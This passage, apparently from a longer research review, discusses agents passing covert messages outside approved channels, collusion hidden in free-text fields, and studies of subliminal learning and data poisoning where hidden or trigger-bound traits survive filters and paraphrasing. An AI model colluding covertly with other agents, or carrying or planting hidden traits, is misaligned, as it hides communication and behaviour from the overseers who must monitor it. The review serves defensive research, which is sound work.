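Many of these messages were in fairly plain English, so the agents didn't need steganography. The agents had no approved channel, so a paraphraser on approved channels would have had nothing to rewrite. OpenAI responded by isolating its test environments further, tightening internet restrictions and monitoring the agents' reasoning more. A server could also close one channel by assigning all file and directory names itself, but agents that can write files could still put messages in the contents.

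### What agents lose without free text

Forms work best for routine reports and worst where agents need to persuade or explain. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compares agents that bargained over supplies in ordinary language with agents that could exchange only structured offers. Removing the language changed how the negotiations went but not the main pattern of results. But with some of OpenAI's less capable models, buyers got a larger share of the gains without it, because the sellers had negotiated better when they could use words. So a company that imposes a form to prevent collusion could also change who gets the better deal.

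Agents can also fill in fixed fields in their own words, which is a compromise between a form and free text. *MAS-PromptBench* (2026) tests this format alongside free text and a stricter structured format. More structure made messages less ambiguous, and agents gained more from automatic improvements to their prompts, but it also limited how freely they could express task-specific details. The compromise keeps more of that detail than the strict format, but a colluding agent could again hide a signal in any free-text field.

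A designer could instead send the explanation to a human overseer and only the form to the other agent. This would suit a status report, where the recipient needs the result more than the reasons. It would suit a negotiation less well, because an agent may need to give its reasons to persuade the other.

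## Does paraphrasing training data stop hidden traits from passing between models?

Paraphrasing training data can weaken a hidden trait, but it hasn't reliably stopped it from passing to the model trained on that data. The choice of paraphrasing model matters a lot, because a model that has the trait can add it to clean text. Even a model without the trait will preserve any part of it that is in the text's content.

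### How lists of numbers can pass on a love of owls

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues trained one model, the student, on text that another model, the teacher, had written. They found that the student can pick up the teacher's traits from text that has nothing to do with them, which they called subliminal learning. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) repeats their basic experiment:

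1. Instruct the teacher to love owls.
2. Have it continue lists of random numbers.
3. Delete any output that refers to owls.
4. Train a copy of the original model, without the instruction, on the remaining lists.

A control student gets the same training on lists from a teacher that had no such instruction.

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that, in the original experiment, students named owls as their favourite animal 48 percentage points more often after training on the owl-loving teacher's numbers. Harmful behaviour also passed from teacher to student through numbers, even after Cloud and colleagues removed those with bad associations.

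The effect is most reliable when teacher and student start as the same model. *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a theorem by Cloud and colleagues that helps explain why. If the two models share their starting weights (the numbers that training adjusts), one small enough training step on any of the teacher's output, whatever its topic, moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. A filter that searches for mentions of owls therefore can't prevent it.

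### Rewording the questions

Paraphrasing looked like a natural remedy because it changes the form of a text, and the form seemed to carry the trait. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues had destroyed the signal just by shuffling the numbers in each list. The order of random numbers means nothing, so shuffling them loses nothing of value.

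Later in 2025, Simon Schrodi and colleagues traced most of the signal to the small share of tokens where teachers with different preferences would have written something different. When they excluded these tokens from training, the effect disappeared. A paraphraser would replace many of these tokens in ordinary prose.

Schrodi and colleagues also tested paraphrasing, but they reworded only the prompts that asked for the numbers. The student still trained on the teacher's exact numbers, which could not have been paraphrased. Hadley and Gultepe describe the result as destroying the signal, while Gisler and colleagues describe it as reducing transmission.

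Rewording the prompts may help because the trait is tied to its context. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a student with a standing instruction that began "You are ChatGPT". The student named the wolf in 97.9% of its answers when tested with the same instruction, but in 13.0% when tested without one. The original model named the wolf 8.9% of the time.

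Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues tested paraphrasing on school mathematics problems with a teacher model's solutions in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (September 2026). GPT-5 wrote 5,184 versions of the instruction that came with each problem, and the team swapped these in at random. Many of the student models still picked up the teacher's favourite animal, so rewording the prompts isn't a dependable defence. The team left the teacher's answers unchanged, so the test doesn't show what rewriting them would do.

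### When the paraphraser has the trait

Gisler and colleagues used the biased teacher itself as the paraphraser. They instructed GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love a particular animal and had it write paraphrases of 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, such as how microscopes work. Another model scored each paraphrase for fidelity, and the team discarded any that scored 0.95 or less out of 1 or contained words connected with the animal. They then trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases.

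The researchers repeated the test for dolphins and eagles using sentences that insulted the animal, such as one calling dolphins "vicious bullies". The table shows how much more often each student named the animal as its favourite than a student trained on an unbiased teacher's paraphrases did.

| Animal | Unrelated sentences | Insulting sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 points | +18.1 points |
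| Eagle | +11.1 points | +12.8 points |
| Owl | +3.6 points (could be chance) | not tested |
| Elephant | +2.6 points | not tested |
| Wolf | +2.1 points | not tested |

The insults made almost no difference, as expected from the theorem. Softened wording is unlikely to explain this, because a second judge model rejected only 1% to 2% of these paraphrases. When the team read the rejected ones, they found seven about dolphins and two about eagles that had weakened or reversed the insult. The team didn't have people rate the paraphrases, so subtle differences in meaning may have remained.

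The original sentences were clean, and the trait came from the paraphraser. The experiment shows that paraphrasing can contaminate data, but it doesn't show that a clean paraphraser would fail to remove a trait already in the data. A developer who paraphrases data with a copy of the student's starting model creates good conditions for subliminal learning, because the paraphraser becomes the teacher.

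### Eleven defences against poisoned data

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, did test a clean paraphraser. They hid a favourable attitude towards one of four targets in a set of up to 52,000 ordinary prompts with short answers. Unlike the owl preference, this attitude also passed between unrelated models. Before training, they applied 11 defences to the data, counting a control that deleted 10% of the samples at random.

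The table shows how often GPT-4.1 mini named the target as its favourite after training on the defended data, which came from Gemma 3, a Google model.

| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random deletion (control) | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Word counts | 72% | 84% | 59% | 36% |
| Word counts, compared with a clean version | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% |
| Model as judge | 74% | 62% | 47% | 34% |
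| Model as judge, told about the attack | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Paraphrase of every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
| Four statistical filters (lowest to highest result) | 50% to 72% | 64% to 82% | 49% to 76% | 30% to 36% |
| Classifier trained on the poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

The four statistical filters convert each sample into a list of numbers and look for unusual ones. For the paraphrase, GPT-5.1-mini rewrote every answer.

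On GPT-4.1 mini, paraphrasing lowered the average rate at which students named the four targets from 60% with the control to 33%. Draganov and colleagues call the reduction from paraphrasing marginal, which understates this result. Only the classifier did about as well, at 32%, and a real defender couldn't build it without samples of the poison. On the larger GPT-4.1, paraphrasing lowered the average from 57% to 39%. Students trained on clean data almost never named the targets, so more than half of the effect survived paraphrasing on both models.

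The UK figure rose from 36% to 52% with paraphrasing. Each figure comes from about 50 questions, so a difference this large could be due to chance.

### What carries the trait

Two explanations of subliminal learning proposed in mid-2026 attribute it to quirks of the particular model, which would explain why it works best between copies of that model.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, argue that most of the effect comes down to a single direction in the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. Adding a fixed list to the activations, called a steering vector, can push a model towards a trait. They computed two such vectors:

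- teacher vector = average activations with the trait instruction − average activations with a neutral one
- student vector = average activations after training − average activations before training

The two vectors pointed in similar directions. When the researchers removed the teacher vector while the teacher wrote its numbers, the student hardly picked up the trait. Removing the student vector after training cut the trait's expression by more than half.

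On this account, a steering vector that makes a model favour cats also has side effects, such as slightly changing which numbers the model picks. Filtering removes mentions of cats but leaves the side effects. A student with the same internal structure can learn the vector from these side effects, but a student with a different structure usually can't. Blank and colleagues found a similar pattern when a biased teacher had paraphrased the training data.

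Hadley and Gultepe argue that the link between the trait and the numbers is essentially noise. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the altered model as both teacher and student. If meaningful associations carried the trait, the noise should have weakened its transmission. Instead, transmission became 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in a Llama model. If the link is essentially noise, even a small change to the data could break it, which fits the result of shuffling the numbers.

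The two teams disagree about the steering vector. Hadley and Gultepe found one in students whose teacher had been steered with a vector, but not in students whose teacher had received an instruction, which is the usual method. Part of the disagreement may come from measurement, since Blank and colleagues derived their teacher vector from the instruction itself, while Hadley and Gultepe derived theirs from prompts such as "Tell me about cats". But Hadley and Gultepe also trained a steering vector directly on the instructed teacher's numbers, and it did not pass on the trait.

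Both explanations imply that the trait should survive paraphrasing if the biased model writes the final wording, and mostly disappear if an unrelated clean model does.

| Test | Who wrote the final answers | Result | Do model quirks explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gisler and colleagues | Biased copy of the student | Trait passed on for some animals | Yes |
| Yanagisawa and colleagues | Biased copy of the student | Trait often passed on | Yes |
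| Draganov and colleagues | Clean, separate model | Trait weakened but passed on | No |

Quirks of Gemma 3 shouldn't affect GPT-4.1, especially after a third model has rewritten the text. Draganov and colleagues suggest that different models learn similar associations from their training text, such as between certain ways of framing an answer and a particular country. If so, the trait would be partly in the content, and a faithful paraphrase would keep it, just as paraphrasing kept the slant in the loan summaries.

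Two details support this. In one sample from the UK data, the teacher listed "bin liners" among things people forget to buy for a party, and the paraphraser changed this to "trash bags", which removed the British expression but kept the choice of item. The attack also worked much better with open-ended prompts, which leave more freedom over what to say. In one test, it succeeded more than 50% of the time with the most open-ended prompts and less than 20% with moderately open-ended ones. Draganov and colleagues haven't identified the features that carry the attitude, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

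None of these three tests used an unrelated clean model to rewrite prose from a biased copy of the student. Paraphrasing should work best in that case, and both explanations predict that it would remove most of the trait.

It's also unclear how many developers need to worry about subliminal learning. Nief et al. and Blank et al. found it only with LoRA, which saves compute by training a small add-on instead of all the model's weights. But *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports transmission without LoRA, from a teacher model steered with a specially trained vector.

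### Markers that authors plant on purpose

Some authors want a trace of their text to survive training so they can prove a company used it. *SIGIL* (Weinberg, 2026) proposes planting markers in documents before publication, such as a rare word or an unusual factual claim, and later testing whether a model shows signs of having been trained on them.

Weinberg measures success by the area under the curve, which is the chance that a model trained on the marked documents scores higher on the test than one that wasn't. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The value was 0.902 without any defence and 0.864 when the developer paraphrased everything. According to Weinberg, an unusual claim survives rewording because it is part of the meaning.

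The explanation is sensible, but the numbers are weak evidence because Weinberg simulated them without training a model or paraphrasing any text. The simulation's formula also adds part of the signal based on the model's size and the type of marker, regardless of how many documents contain a marker. This may have made the markers look harder to remove than they are.

### What it costs to rewrite a corpus

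A paraphraser has to generate about as much text as the original data contains. If it costs as much per token as the teacher, paraphrasing roughly doubles the cost of producing the data. The developer pays this once, whereas paraphrasing prompts as a defence adds to the cost of every request.

Some paraphrases fail the fidelity check, so more must be generated than are needed. To get 10,000 usable paraphrases, Gisler and colleagues generated 15,000 to 16,000 of the unrelated sentences and 50,000 of the insulting ones, which the paraphraser handled less well.

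Paraphrasing the training data can leave the student learning nearly as much. In Roger's experiment, Claude learned mathematics almost as well from paraphrased reasoning as from the originals. The loss can be larger when the student needs to learn from the wording itself, as when normalization deleted the disguised texts that a detector needed for training.

### Changing the training or examining the result

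A developer can instead leave the data alone and limit what the student learns from it. Yanagisawa and colleagues propose "liminal training", which penalizes the student for moving away from its original behaviour:

loss = error on the training data + λ × difference from the original model

The weight λ is 1 for the first of three passes through the data and then falls steadily to 0. On the mathematics data, ordinary training raised the average probability of naming the teacher's animal by 3.3 percentage points, and liminal training raised it by 0.9. Mathematics accuracy rose by almost the same amount on average, 23.0 points with ordinary training and 22.2 with liminal training, but Llama 3 8B gained 7.3 points less with liminal training. The protection was also incomplete. In the worst case, a Gemma student's probability of naming the wolf rose from 3% to 57% with ordinary training and to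 23% with liminal training.

In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and Fan (2026) used a narrower penalty that limited how far the student model could move along the direction associated with a trait. This cut the transfer of malicious responses from 29.55% to 6.45% with little loss of accuracy, but the developer has to know which trait to look for.

Egan and colleagues try to find an unknown trait by examining the trained model. They have the suspect teacher write data for several different tasks and train a separate copy of the student on each. A trait should change the weights in much the same way every time, while the skills needed vary from task to task. If the changes in different directions vary independently, the method divides the average change in each direction by its variance. Here is an invented example with four tasks:

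| Direction | Change in each task | Average | Variance | Average ÷ variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait | 0.9, 1.1, 0.9, 1.1 | 1 | 0.01 | 100 |
| Skill | 1, 1, 9, 9 | 5 | 16 | 0.3 |

The skill accounts for most of the average, but the trait stands out after the division. The developer can then amplify the change in that direction to see what it does. In the tests, this made models mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions. Removing the right amount of the change suppressed the preference with almost no effect on the task.

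The method always returns some direction, even if there is no trait, so a person has to interpret the result. Egan and colleagues tested it only on animal preferences in one small model trained with LoRA. They left open whether it would work for a trait that appears only in certain situations.

Traits that appear only after a trigger phrase are also harder to find by questioning the model. When Draganov and colleagues asked poisoned models questions such as "What's your favourite thing?", a judge model flagged something wrong in every evaluation, compared with 30% for a clean model. The same questions worked much less well on models with a triggered trait, and paraphrasing the training data hadn't removed that kind of trait either.
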